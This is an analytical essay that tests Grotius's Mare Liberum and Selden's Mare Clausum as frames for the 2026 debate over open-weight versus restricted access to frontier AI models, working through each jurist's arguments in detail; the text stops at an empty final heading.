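# Grotius, Selden and Open or Closed AI: Testing the Free-Sea Dispute as a Frame for Access to Frontier Models

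## The dispute over the sea and the dispute over AI models

In the early seventeenth century, European jurists argued over whether anyone could own the sea. The Dutch lawyer Hugo Grotius held in *Mare Liberum* (*The Free Sea*, 1609) that nobody could. The English lawyer John Selden answered in *Mare Clausum* (*The Closed Sea*, 1635) that states could own it and had done so in practice. In 2026, AI companies and governments are arguing over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some want developers to publish these models for anyone to download, while others want developers to keep the most dangerous ones on their own machines and control who uses them. Both disputes are about whether anyone may rightly keep others from using something that many people want to use.

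### From the Santa Catarina to Mare Clausum

Spain and Portugal had divided the oceans between them by papal grant and by the Treaty of Tordesillas (1494). Portugal claimed exclusive access to the East Indies, but Dutch merchants sailed there anyway. In February 1603 the Dutch captain Jakob van Heemskerck captured a Portuguese ship, the Santa Catarina, in the Straits of Singapore. The historian David Armitage, in his introduction to Grotius's *The Free Sea* (2004), reports that the cargo sold in Amsterdam for more than three million guilders, slightly less than the English government's annual revenue. A prize of that size needed a legal defence, and the Dutch East India Company asked Grotius, who was twenty-one, to write it.

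In 1604 Grotius wrote the company a long commentary on the law of prize, arguing that van Heemskerck had taken the ship as booty in a just war. He never published the whole work, and the manuscript resurfaced only in 1864, at a sale of family papers. In the autumn of 1608 the Dutch and the Spanish were negotiating a truce, and Dutch access to Asian markets was one of the issues. The company's Zeeland chamber pressed Grotius to prepare the twelfth chapter for print, and it came out anonymously in Leiden the next spring as *Mare Liberum*.

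Grotius left the Santa Catarina out of the book. The work had begun as a brief for one client but now read as a general statement of the freedom to sail and trade, a freedom the client was denying to others by the 1650s, according to *Against the Grotian Tradition* in the London Review of Books. In the best-known part of the argument, Grotius reasoned that the sea stays common to all because nobody can take physical hold of it and no amount of use seems to exhaust it. The Catholic Church put the work on its Index of prohibited books in January 1610 because the book denied that a pope could give the Indies away.

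The Scottish jurist William Welwod replied in 1613, in *An Abridgement of All Sea-Lawes*. He suspected that the talk of the East Indies was a cover for letting Dutch herring fleets fish off Scotland. He argued from Roman law and Scripture that a nation could occupy the waters along its coast and acquire exclusive rights in them, but he conceded that the high seas should stay free. Grotius came across the book that year in London, where he was a delegate to an Anglo-Dutch conference on the colonies. He wrote a long answer around 1615 but did not publish it. Selden drafted *Mare Clausum* around 1618, but it was not published until 1635. By then Justo Seraphim de Freitas had answered Grotius for Portugal (1625) and Juan Solórzano Pereira for Spain (1629).

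The dispute between Grotius and Selden involved at least five parties, and the two men never really debated each other. Armitage notes that Welwod's response was the only one Grotius wrote a reply to.

Focusing on Grotius and Selden also leaves out much earlier practice. Sicking (2024), in *Mare liberum, mare clausum en de territoriale wateren*, describes how several states already claimed stretches of sea in the Middle Ages. Venice regarded the Adriatic as its own, and Genoa claimed the Ligurian Sea, where it levied tolls and could forbid passage. Denmark-Norway claimed the northern waters as far as Greenland, at first because it believed that land joined Norway to Greenland and that the sea between them was a bay. When this proved wrong, the crown justified the same claim on other grounds.

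The county of Flanders claimed less of the sea. Its count exercised jurisdiction over the "Flemish stream", a belt of water between Dunkirk and Cadzand that extended as far out as sailors could still see the coast. Foreigners accepted his jurisdiction. When robbers took goods from Hanseatic merchants' ships there, the merchants demanded justice from the count. A claim to a few miles of coastal water implies that the water beyond is free, and Sicking finds that other countries around the North Sea adopted the Flemish distinction between the two.

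On this evidence he reverses the usual story, both here and in an English chapter, *Beyond the Free Sea* (2025). He argues that the free sea was the old idea, from Roman law and the medieval commentaries on it, and that the closed sea was an early modern novelty shaped by the Iberian division of the oceans. That thesis fits Flanders better than Venice or Denmark, whose claims to whole seas already look much like closed seas. Perhaps Spain and Portugal mainly added scale. This objection doesn't affect his more useful finding that a state could rule its coastal waters and leave the ocean free. The lawyers of Grotius's day were therefore not limited to choosing between a wholly open sea and a wholly closed one.

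### What a release gives away

The dispute in 2026 is over a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which are stored in one or more files. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight release publishes the weights for download, with or without the training data and code. Under restricted access, the developer keeps the weights private and lets chosen users, or paying users subject to rules, send queries to the model. The hardware needed varies widely. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised machines while others fit on a personal device.

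A hospital that wants help with diagnoses can use a hosted model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, or download a model. It reaches a hosted model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), and sends every case it asks about to the provider's computers. With a downloaded model, patients' records can stay in the building. Downloading is a realistic option. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, cite a study of complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital in which Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 did about as well as leading proprietary models. The hospital can also train its copy further on its own material, which engineers call fine-tuning, combine it with other models, and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, summarize these benefits as autonomy and privacy,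 which access through an API does not guarantee.

The same freedom removes the provider's safeguards. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes how Anthropic, which makes Claude, screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. Users who run a downloaded model face no such screening, and the developer cannot revoke their copies. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

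A user who has only the weights, however, can run and modify a model but cannot see what went into it, and few users could afford to train it again even with full instructions. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024 that requires code and information about the training data as well as the weights. Paris and colleagues point out that many models their makers call "open" do not meet this definition.

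A developer has many options between full release and secrecy. It can publish everything, including the training data. It can publish the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, as Meta did with Llama. It can keep the weights private and sell queries to the public, or give access only to partners it chooses, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. It can also keep the model's existence secret.

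Nobel and colleagues think that describing AI models as simply "open" or "closed" does real damage. They divide an AI system into eight components, running from the chips through the data, code and weights to the people who do the work, and argue that each can be open to its own degree. They warn that lawmakers who see openness as all-or-nothing will start to treat outright prohibition as a normal option. Their example is a California bill, vetoed in 2024, whose safety duties no developer of an open-weight frontier model could have met, because a developer cannot patch or police copies it no longer controls. Sicking makes a similar correction to the history of the sea, although neither work mentions the other's subject. Still, the weights deserve most of the attention they get, because publishing them permanently gives outsiders a working model, while publishing a system prompt (the developer's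 standing instructions to a model) gives them some information about a product.

### Two positions in 2026

Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, and cites an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. In July 2026, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Four days later, on 24 July, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter defending open weights. Tom's Hardware observed in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do, signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026),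 but Anthropic did not. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter, which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

The signers' case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is largely about dependence. Few organisations can train an advanced model, but a start-up or university that can download one can build on it without paying frontier prices for every task or being locked into one supplier. When many firms adapt the same models, they compete, and prices fall. The signers admit that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Ben Brooks puts the worry about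 power more sharply in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warning of "digital feudalism", in which people rely on services they can neither examine nor change. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues on strategic grounds that most governments and universities will never be able to build a frontier model, so they will build on open ones, and that if American firms stop releasing them, the world will build on China's. Chinese models already made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

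Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied on 27 July and granted much of this. He wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. His concern is with models strong enough to help someone carry out a cyberattack or biological attack. A developer can hardly apply guardrails to published weights or monitor their use, and it cannot withdraw them. He also does not accept that broad access must favour the defence. In biology he fears the reverse, because a capable model might help an attacker quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while the defence would take years even if everything went well. He therefore wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. In a June essay, quoted in BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block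 Unsafe AI*, he had written that the release of frontier models "should be blocked or reversed" if they fail high safety standards. Nobody can reverse an open-weight release, so under such a regime a developer of open models would have to get the testing right the first time.

The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Both accept that publication is irreversible, which is also the starting point of *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), and both reject a ban on open weights as a category. They disagree about whether wide access to a very capable model helps defenders more than attackers, and neither text settles that question. The letter asserts that it does, citing open-source software as the precedent. Amodei thinks the opposite is "at least as likely" and wants to settle the question by testing.

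Governments are also hard to sort into camps. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concludes that Beijing wants both openness and security and has yet to decide how to balance them. Xi Jinping said in a July speech that "we must" encourage open source and openness, which some observers took as China's final word, but he also called for "security and controllability" in the same speech.

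### Earlier comparisons of AI with the sea

Several writers have compared AI with the sea, usually briefly and usually with something other than model weights in mind. An essay on Duck of Minerva (2023), a blog about world politics, comes closest to Grotius. It argues that the questions he and others raised about the freedom of the oceans apply to the regulation of AI: how freely data should circulate, how far governments should steer it, and what part private companies should play. The essay compares data to the ocean and ChatGPT to a ship sailing on it. It then turns to the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea and the Atlantic slave trade, but never discusses Grotius's reasons for thinking the sea free or mentions Selden's for thinking it could be owned. One reader complained in the comments that the essay began with a good idea but did not really use it.

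Other comparisons start from the modern treaty. In a speech to the AI International Accord Roundtable, Paul Nemitz recommended the UN convention as the model for a binding agreement on AI because it drew in many states, set up a court, and set rules for depths that no one had yet seen. UNCLOS Debate's *Model of UNCLOS useful for governance of other global commons* extends the suggestion to outer space and cyberspace. A related literature studies commons, or resources that a group shares and governs together. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces that idea from pastures and forests to software, then data, then AI. It examines how people can manage what they share, whereas Grotius and Selden argued over the prior question of whether the sea had to be shared at all.

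Nobody appears to have tested the premises of *Mare Liberum* and *Mare Clausum* one by one against model weights. Most of the parallels below are therefore new, and this report credits earlier writers for any they have drawn. The analogy compares the model to the sea, rather than to a ship on an ocean of data, and is somewhat strained from the start.

Grotius thought the sea too fluid for anyone to hold, in the sense of keeping other people away from it. A company can hold a model's weights in that sense while they sit on its own servers, but perhaps only until somebody publishes or steals them. Use doesn't diminish the sea or the weights, since a second ship finds as much sea as the first and a copied file is as good as the original, but using the machines that run a model leaves less capacity for others. On harm to others, Grotius himself wanted common things open to use only "without the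 damage of all", and most of Amodei's case would fit within that condition. The comparison is weakest on the question of who made the thing, because no one made the sea and somebody paid a great deal to train the model. On regulation, jurists of the period distinguished ownership (*dominium*) from jurisdiction (*imperium*), the authority to make and enforce rules without owning what they govern. The count of Flanders could punish a robbery in the Flemish stream without claiming to own the water, and a government might likewise make rules for a model that belongs to a company, or to nobody.

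## Grotius's argument that the sea cannot be owned

Before Grotius turns to the sea in the fifth chapter of *The Free Sea*, he argues that Portugal did not own the lands it sailed to. Java and the Moluccas had their own kings and laws when the Portuguese arrived, and seeing a place first doesn't make anyone its owner. To find a thing, he writes, is to lay hold of it with the hands. Most of his argument about the sea depends on the same idea.

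### Where ownership comes from

Grotius starts with a history of property. At first nobody owned anything, and to call a thing common meant only that anyone could use it. People gradually came to own things, beginning with food and drink, because using them destroys them, and then clothes and other movable goods, because they wear out. Fields came last. A field survives use, but its crops do not, and there was not enough land for everyone to farm and graze it in common. In each case people made a thing their own by taking physical hold of it when nobody yet owned it, which Roman lawyers called occupation. A person occupies a movable thing by seizing it, and land by building on it or marking its boundaries.

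From this history he draws two conclusions and applies both to the sea. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. All ownership begins in occupation.
2. So nobody can own what nobody can occupy, or what nobody has yet occupied.
3. The sea is too vast for anyone to occupy.
4. So nobody can own the sea.
5. Nature made some things in such a way that one person can use them and still leave enough for everyone else. These must always stay as common as they were at the beginning.
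6. The sea is one of these things, for sailing and for fishing alike.
7. So the sea must stay common.

Steps 1 to 4 form an argument from occupation, and steps 5 to 7 form an argument from sufficiency. Grotius knew that he was making two arguments. He writes that the air is common "for a double reason", because nobody can possess it and because everyone is owed its use, and that the sea is common for the same reasons.

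Grotius uses "common" to mean common to the whole human race. A river can be public, belonging to the people whose land it crosses, and they may lease out the fishing in it, but the sea belongs to no people. Not everything in the sea is common, however. Grotius recalls a scene from Plautus's comedy *The Rope* in which a fisherman agrees that the sea is everybody's but insists that whatever his net has caught is his.

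### What survives if one argument fails

In his unpublished reply to Welwod, the *Defense of Chapter V*, Grotius calls the argument from occupation the "physical" reason and the argument from sufficiency the "moral" one. He also explains the moral reason more fully. He argues that by nature people may take things out of the common stock only for a good cause, and he finds two. Some goods perish in use, so people who held them in common would quarrel over them. Land bears little unless somebody works it, and hard-working people would resent it if others who had done less took as much of the crop. Neither cause applies to the sea, because use doesn't impair it and it needs no cultivation.

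Grotius also considers an opponent who says that a state may forbid fishing because, unlike sailing, it takes something away. He replies that even if this is so, nobody can occupy the sea, and that is sufficient reason by itself to reject the opponent's conclusion. Eric Mack reads the theory similarly in Liberty Fund's *The Free See*. On his account, a person comes to own an unowned thing only by taking possession of it, and only if other people's use would interfere with the owner's. The sea meets neither condition, and failing either would be enough to rule out ownership.

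The two halves of the argument, that the sea is sufficient for everyone and that nobody can enclose it, don't prove quite the same thing. If ships began to crowd each other out, the argument from sufficiency would fail. The sea would then be unowned only because nobody was able to enclose it, and that could change. When Grotius restated his case in *The General Rights of Things*, a chapter of *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), he added that nations could not have agreed on boundaries in the ocean because most of it was unknown. That was a decent reason in 1625, but it no longer applied once people had charted the ocean.

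If someone did manage to enclose the ocean, the remaining argument against owning it would be that there is enough for everyone. Grotius doesn't always think this rules out ownership. He thinks a landowner must let a harmless traveller cross, and a people that owns a river must let anyone drink from it, yet the landowner and the people are still owners. So sufficiency alone may give outsiders a right to use a thing without showing that nobody owns it. But Grotius also says that even if someone could enclose the open sea, they could hardly do so without hindering its common use, and he treats that as a reason to forbid it. Mack's reading is therefore fair, though the weaker reading fits more of the examples.

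Dutch merchants wanted to sail to the Moluccas whether or not anyone owned the sea, so the difference between a right to use it and a claim that nobody owned it mattered little to them. The difference matters more for AI models. A right to use a model could be met by letting people send it queries, whereas a claim that nobody owns the weights would support letting people copy them.

### The creek, the piles and the imaginary line

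Grotius allows some private property at the water's edge. Anyone may build on the shore and then owns the ground underneath, which belonged to nobody before. Anyone may also drive piles into the seabed, or fence off a creek and keep other fishermen out as if it were a private lake. His example is the Roman general Lucullus, who cut through a hill near Naples to let the sea into his estate.

Grotius takes the limits on these exceptions from the Roman jurists. Celsus says that piles belong to whoever laid them, but Grotius adds that this does not apply if they make the sea worse for others. Labeo would forbid any structure that damaged a harbour or a shipping route. Even the Roman people, who governed the shores of their empire, could not stop anyone from coming down to the water to dry nets.

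Ownership of this sort also ends when occupation ends. If a building on the shore collapses and somebody else builds on the spot, the first builder has no claim. Grotius compares the shore to a wild animal, which belongs to its captor until it gets away. Things that resist possession, as he puts it, have to be held continuously. Once a man has taken hold of most other property, such as a coat, it stays his while he means to keep it, even if he leaves it at home.

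Portugal could not bring its claim under these exceptions. Grotius insists that the dispute was about the ocean between two worlds, not a bay, a strait or the water visible from shore. Portugal had not ringed that ocean with garrisons, as states do on land, to shut out whomever it liked. Some lawyers held that the sea belongs to whoever controls the nearest harbours and shores, but the Portuguese had only a few garrisons of their own along that huge coast. For the rest they relied on "a certain imaginary line" dividing the world between themselves and Spain. If drawing a line were enough for possession, he says, the geometers would long ago have taken the earth from us and the astronomers the heavens. He also rejects the claim that sailing there first gave Portugal title, because a ship leaves nothing behind it but its track.

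Grotius accepts that states may draw lines at sea to settle which of them will try offenders caught in which waters, and such an agreement binds the states that made it. He draws on a private case from the jurist Ulpian, in which the owner of two seaside estates sells one on condition that nobody fishes in a certain place. The condition cannot restrict the sea itself, which is open to all, but the buyer and later holders of the estate must keep the promise. To the extent that it rests on contract, a licence attached to an open-weight model resembles that condition of sale, because it binds the people who accept its terms but does not restrict access to the file itself.

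### Why long use and custom make no difference

A state that cannot show occupation may still claim to own a stretch of water because it has controlled it for a long time. Lawyers call this prescription, which means acquiring a right through long and undisturbed possession. Grotius answers this claim in the seventh chapter, drawing on the Spanish jurist Fernando Vázquez de Menchaca, whom he quotes against Spain and Portugal.

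Grotius objects that prescription is a device of civil law, the law a state makes for its own citizens, so it cannot settle a dispute between independent peoples. It also applies only to things that someone can possess, which the sea is not. Some lawyers thought that use from time out of mind was different, because it let a court presume that a prince had once granted the right and that the record was lost. Grotius replies that nobody has ever been lord of all mankind, so nobody could have made such a grant against everyone else. Other lawyers appealed to custom instead. Grotius thinks this changes only the word, since custom is a kind of human law and cannot override perpetual natural law.

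He then argues that Portugal would lose even if long use could create ownership of the sea. A claimant would have to show that its use had been exclusive since beyond memory, and that others knew they were shut out and put up with it. The Portuguese had reached Malacca and the islands beyond it less than a century before the Dutch first sailed there in 1595. Spain had contested the waters around the Moluccas since 1519, the French and English had forced their way in, and the coastal peoples of Africa and Asia had never stopped fishing and sailing off their shores.

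The weak point in this chapter is the word "perpetual". By Grotius's own account, the land was also common at first, and human practice lawfully divided it. In a passage that Grotius quotes, Vázquez asks why practice could not also divide the sea, and answers that dividing the land was expedient and dividing the sea was not. This is the argument from sufficiency again. If it holds, there was never a good reason to take the sea out of common use, and long practice cannot supply one. Otherwise, the sea looks more like land that nobody has divided yet, which also weakens the case against custom.

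A later chapter, on trade, adds that where people are free to do a thing or not, neither doing it nor neglecting it for a thousand years takes away that freedom. The Dutch therefore did not lose their right to trade with the Indies by not using it.

### Welwod's objections and the *Defense*

Welwod, who disputed only coastal waters, accepted that ownership begins in possession. But he thought the sea could meet that test, and he too cited Roman law. According to the jurist Paulus, a man who wants to possess an estate needn't walk over every clod of it. He can enter any part, intending to hold the whole up to its boundary. Welwod asked what prevented anyone from doing the same at sea.

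Selden also answered the objection that the sea is always changing. He argued that it remains the same sea, in the same place, while its water comes and goes, just as a legion remains the same legion after every soldier has been replaced and a ship remains the same ship after carpenters have changed every plank. He said God had given people the wit to find boundaries at sea with a compass and a sounding line, and he noted that the medieval jurist Bartolus had allowed coastal rulers at least a hundred miles.

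Grotius rejects the comparison with the ship because, he says, a ship changes little by little, while the parts of the sea never stand still. Even if somebody did occupy a stretch of sea, its motion would make it as hard to keep as a wild animal, which needs a constant guard. But he also says that Welwod is tiring himself needlessly, since motion is not the main reason why nobody can occupy the sea. The physical reason is that nothing encloses it, and its fluidity matters only because a fluid has no edges of its own. People own wine by owning the vessel, and a river by way of its banks, but nobody can possess the ocean this way because the sea surrounds the land and not the other way about.

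This also lets Grotius answer the argument about the estate. Paulus was writing about land that somebody had already bounded. A person who enters one part of a bounded thing can take possession of the whole, but entering part of an unbounded thing gains at most that part. Even on land, Grotius notes, an army that invades another man's estate gets only the ground it enters. A sailor gets less than that, because he cannot stand on the water and the sea holds him rather than the reverse. Any possession the ship might have had ends when it moves on.

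On boundaries, Grotius replies that a line that exists only in the mind cannot begin ownership. Two people can imagine the same line around the same water at the same time, and both would then own all of it. Nobody else could tell who had thought of it first. But two people cannot both take hold of the same physical object at once, and onlookers can see who got there first. On this view, occupation shows everyone who the owner is. Welwod might have answered that a king can make his line public on a chart, but two kings can publish charts that overlap, and Grotius's objection would then apply to the charts.

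Grotius also asks why, if a state can own a hundred miles of sea, it cannot own a hundred and fifty, or two hundred. This is less convincing, since the lack of an obvious limit doesn't show that a state can own none of the sea near its shore. Grotius himself seems to have later accepted something like this. Armitage notes in his introduction to Grotius that by 1625 Grotius agreed with Welwod that territorial waters could be possessed.

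### Necessity

Welwod had complained that common ownership breeds neglect and discord. In answering him, Grotius claims that necessity "makes common again things formerly owned," a principle that applies well beyond the sea. When food runs short on a ship, the passengers must pool what they have, and when a fire is spreading, people may pull down a neighbour's house to stop it.

He explains why in *The General Rights of Things*. The people who first divided up the world would have wanted to depart as little as possible from natural fairness, so they must have meant to leave an exception for extreme need. A starving man who takes bread is not a thief, since he is using a right that the owners never extinguished. Grotius limits this right. The person in need must first try a magistrate or ask the owner, may not take from someone in equal need, and must return or pay for what he took when he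 can, because his permission lasted only as long as the emergency.

Grotius did not have copyable goods in mind, so the conditions fit AI models awkwardly. If a new disease were spreading and one company's unreleased model could help find a treatment, his rule would support making the company run the model for the doctors who needed it, and paying the company afterwards. It would not easily support publishing the weights, because they would stay public after the emergency and nobody could give them back.

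### The argument with "model weights" in place of "the sea"

Defending open weights with Grotius's argument requires substituting model weights for the sea. This substitution is not in his text, but it preserves the argument's form.

1. Ownership begins when someone takes physical hold of a thing or puts bounds round it.
2. Nobody can take lasting hold of a frontier model's weights.
3. So nobody can own them.
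4. Things that one person can use while leaving enough for everyone else must stay common.
5. Model weights are such a thing.
6. So the weights must stay common.
7. Neither custom nor a long practice of keeping models private can change this.
8. So no company or government may rightly stop others from downloading and running them.

A company seems able to hold a model's weights. Weights on its own servers resemble wine in a vessel or a creek enclosed by stakes, both of which Grotius thought people could own. A leak is a harder case. A man whose coat is stolen still owns it, while a hunter whose deer escapes no longer owns the deer. Whether a stolen model is more like the coat or the deer depends on how hard weights are to contain and whether anyone could recover them, which are both empirical questions.

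The claim that there is enough for everyone depends on whether "using" a model means only having a copy or also running it. If it includes running the model, the claim also depends on how much each user who runs it reduces what is left for the others.

Grotius was also writing about things made by nature, a condition the restated argument omits. The sea needed no cultivation. Labour was one of his two reasons for allowing property in land, and a model takes far more labour than a field. His rule about piles raises a similar difficulty. He forbade enclosures that spoiled something people were already using, but a developer that trains a model and keeps it private encloses something that did not exist before. A defender of open weights therefore has to explain why something made at great expense should count as common at all.

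The rule about piles also assumes that the common use is worth protecting because it is harmless. Ships sailing to the Moluccas harmed only Portuguese merchants, who lost business. Applying the rule to AI models requires separate evidence on whether people who download a powerful model hurt others, and how much more harm they do than they could have done without it.

The step about custom may be the easiest to apply to AI. If model weights were common, several years of selling access to private models would not give the sellers a right to keep them private. But developers of open models could appeal to the rule from the chapter on trade, under which a company that has freely published its models for years has not bound itself to publish the next one.

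Even if all of this held, showing that nobody owns the weights would not show that no government may restrict downloads.

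## Selden's argument that the sea can be owned

Grotius accepted that land had once been as common as the sea and that people had lawfully divided it. Selden, his English opponent, saw no reason why they could not divide the sea as well. He makes his case in *Mare Clausum*, which Marchamont Nedham published in English in 1652 as *Of the dominion or ownership of the sea two books*. Book I argues as a matter of law that a state can own a sea. Book II argues as a matter of fact that the British crown owns the seas around Britain, which Selden thought it "utterly in vain" to discuss until he had proved the first point. Nedham wrote for the republic that followed the execution of Charles I, and he replaced the dedication to the king with one to Parliament. Somos (2014), in *Varieties of secularisation in English and Dutch public and international law*, reports that scholars generally trust the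 translation, though he finds a few changes that suited the new regime.

### What nature commands and what it only permits

In his third chapter, Selden divides natural law into two kinds. Obligatory natural law covers what nature commands, such as giving everyone their due, and what it forbids, such as swearing falsely. Permissive natural law covers acts that are "neither commanded nor forbidden, but permitted", such as buying, selling and setting the terms of a contract. People may add to an obligatory rule to make it clearer or easier to follow, but they may not weaken it. They may change a permissive rule whenever they see fit. A town may therefore ban trading on Sundays, although nature permits trade every day, but it may not license perjury.

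This distinction lets Selden accept much of what the Roman jurists had said about the sea. If natural law commands that everyone be free to sail and fish where they like, no custom can change that, and Grotius was right that long use could not support Portugal's claim. If natural law only permits this common use, nations may end it in a particular sea by agreement or custom, as they did with land. Ziskind (1973), in *International Law and Ancient Sources*, notes that Selden rested natural law on a few broad moral principles that Jewish tradition traced to Noah. A natural law with so few commands leaves more for custom to settle.

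Selden still has to show that common use of the sea is permitted rather than required, and he turns first to Scripture. In Genesis, God gives Adam, and later Noah and his sons, dominion over the earth and over the fish of the sea in the same grant. God does not tell them whether to hold these things jointly or divide them, so Selden infers that they may do either, and that the same freedom applies to land and sea because they received both together.

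Selden also has to explain how common things become private, and he thinks it happens by consent. When people first divided the land, each gave up an old share in whatever went to someone else, as heirs do when they split an estate. But heirs who divide only half of an estate still own the other half together, so the first division doesn't explain how anyone could come to own the places nobody received. Selden concludes that people must also have agreed, in words or by custom, that vacant places would go to whoever first took bodily possession of them and meant to keep them. He illustrates the rule with Acanthus, a Thracian town whose inhabitants had fled. Andrian and Chalcidian colonists each sent a man to claim it. The Chalcidian ran faster, but the Andrian threw his javelin into the gate. Three cities arbitrated and split two to one for the Andrians, but everyone involved assumed that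 the town belonged to whoever had taken it first.

In *The Free Sea*, occupation creates ownership by itself. For Selden, it does so only because people have agreed that it should, and he could quote Grotius's later book, *The Rights of War and Peace*, in support. Consent also makes ownership hard to undo, because natural law allows people to divide things or leave them in common but requires them to keep their agreements. Nobody may therefore take over a neighbour's field on the ground that fields were once common. Selden describes Adam as owner of the world, and Somos reads him as making all property private from the beginning. But Selden also makes Noah and his sons joint owners, and he allows that private property could have grown out of either arrangement.

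### Custom as evidence

Selden's other evidence is what nations have done. He argues that people can learn what nature permits by looking at the laws and customs of different peoples, just as they learn what a climate will bear by watching which plants grow there. If many famous nations have owned seas, then either nature permits it or those nations have "erred against Nature" for centuries, and he supposes nobody believes the latter. Somos thinks nobody before Selden had relied so heavily on history, both as a source of law and as the way to find out what the law is.

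Selden states the limits of this method. He does not trust custom on religion, because rulers shape worship to suit themselves. He relies on the customs of "the more civilized and more eminent" nations rather than those of all nations, because nobody knows how many nations there are, and inland peoples have no customs about shipwrecks. This lets him choose which nations count as evidence.

Selden's survey fills eleven of the twenty-six chapters of Book I and runs from King Minos of Crete to his own day. One entry describes a grant made in 1583 by King Frederick II of Denmark and Norway, which allowed the Muscovy Company, a group of English merchants trading with Russia, to use the Norwegian sea for a limited time. The company paid him every year, he kept other merchants out, and the grant was to lapse if his peace with Russia ended. Selden says that Frederick acted just like a landlord letting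 land. The grant is useful evidence because the merchants were foreigners, and by paying they seemed to accept that the sea was his to let.

Selden's Ottoman example involves force. The sultan built two castles facing each other across the narrowest part of the Hellespont, the strait that leads from the Aegean towards Constantinople. He armed them with enormous guns and ordered their governors to sink any ship that tried to pass without permission. Selden writes that this is "plainly to domineer over the Sea" and that it agrees with the sultan's title of lord of the White and Black Seas. He treats both the guns and the Danish lease as evidence of dominion over the sea.

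Roman law was the main obstacle, since several of its jurists had called the sea common to all. Selden answers that the law in Justinian's books is not the law of nature, and that later nations had dropped parts of it. The Byzantine emperor Leo had condemned the old rule about the sea as unjust, and for more than five centuries afterwards coastal landowners drew rents from fishing stations in the water off their estates. The same jurists had called the shore common, although Rome collected customs duties in its ports. Scholars usually translated the emperor Antoninus's famous reply to a shipwrecked man as saying that he was lord of the world but the law was lord of the sea. Selden changes the punctuation of the Greek so that the emperor claims the whole world and merely refers a dispute about wrecked goods to the custom of the sea. Ziskind objects that Selden never deals with the jurist Marcianus,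 who had said without qualification that the sea is common by natural law. Selden does quote Marcianus among his opponents, but answers him only together with the others.

### Moving water

Custom could not justify owning the sea if owning it were physically impossible, so Selden turns to Grotius's claims about the sea's nature. He points out that rivers run more than the sea does, yet people own them. The channel stays in place even though the water runs off. In the German empire, the emperor counted rivers among his private property and drew an income from their fisheries. Selden thinks a river and a sea differ only in size, and that ordinary speech shows this. Luke calls the water at Tiberias a lake, while the other evangelists call it a sea.

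Air is a bolder example, because Grotius had used it as his model of a thing nobody can own. Selden replies that in Roman law whoever owns a house and its ground also owns the space above. Neighbours can acquire rights in that space, for instance to stop the owner from building higher and blocking their light. Wind blowing through the space does not change who owns it. Selden adds that anyone who still thinks movement rules out ownership should turn to Heraclitus, who taught that everything changes at every moment, and admit that they do not own their clothes or money either.

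These examples refute the idea that nobody can own a thing that moves. But they don't answer Grotius's point that the sea surrounds the land and has nothing around it, because a river has banks and the air over a house is bounded by the edges of the plot beneath it. The dispute therefore shifts from movement to boundaries.

### Lines on the sea

Selden answers that when one thing surrounds another, the inner thing still marks an edge of the outer one, so a coast can bound a sea as well as a hedge bounds a field. He would mark boundaries on open water with lines between headlands, rocks and islands, and with the compass and degrees of latitude and longitude. European colonists in America already used degrees to mark the limits of their land, and he says degrees are as easy to find at sea as on land. He was too optimistic about longitude, which sailors could not measure reliably until the eighteenth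 century.

States had drawn such lines before. A treaty between Rome and King Antiochus of Syria used two headlands in Cilicia, and one between Britain and Spain used the equator. Jewish jurists had to know where duties such as tithing applied, so they imagined a cord stretched over the sea from a mountain in the north to the river of Egypt, and counted the islands inside it as part of the land of Israel. Selden also cites the pope's line between Spain and Portugal, which Grotius had mocked. As Ziskind observes, he uses it only to show that people can mark out the sea, so his argument does not depend on whether the pope had any right to give it away.

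Grotius objected to imaginary lines because two claimants can imagine the same one. Selden's theory of consent suggests an answer, though he does not spell it out. A line is binding when the parties have agreed on it or have long treated it as settled, but it binds only those parties. The Dutch had never accepted the pope's line, so it showed them what Portugal claimed but gave them no reason to stay out.

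Selden gives less attention to the argument that the sea has room for everyone. He says that an owner who lets others light a candle from his own still owns the candle, and that the sea's pearls can run out anyway. He treats free passage the same way, arguing that letting travellers cross a field does not make it theirs and that an owner who fears harm from them may refuse. Turning away harmless strangers may be inhumane, but Selden regards that as a failure of charity, which does not affect who owns the land or the sea.

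### The claim to the British seas

In Book II, Selden argues that Britain's rulers had possessed the surrounding seas through every change of regime, from the ancient Britons to the Stuarts. He looks for acts of possession: sending ships to defend a sea, making rules for those who sail on it, taking profits from it and, above all, letting others in or keeping them out at will. He extends the British sea south and east to the shores of the continent, and north and west as far as the English, Scots and Irish possess the ocean. He ends with verses that Grotius had written for the accession of James I, in which the king's power extends over both land and sea.

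### How much the record proves

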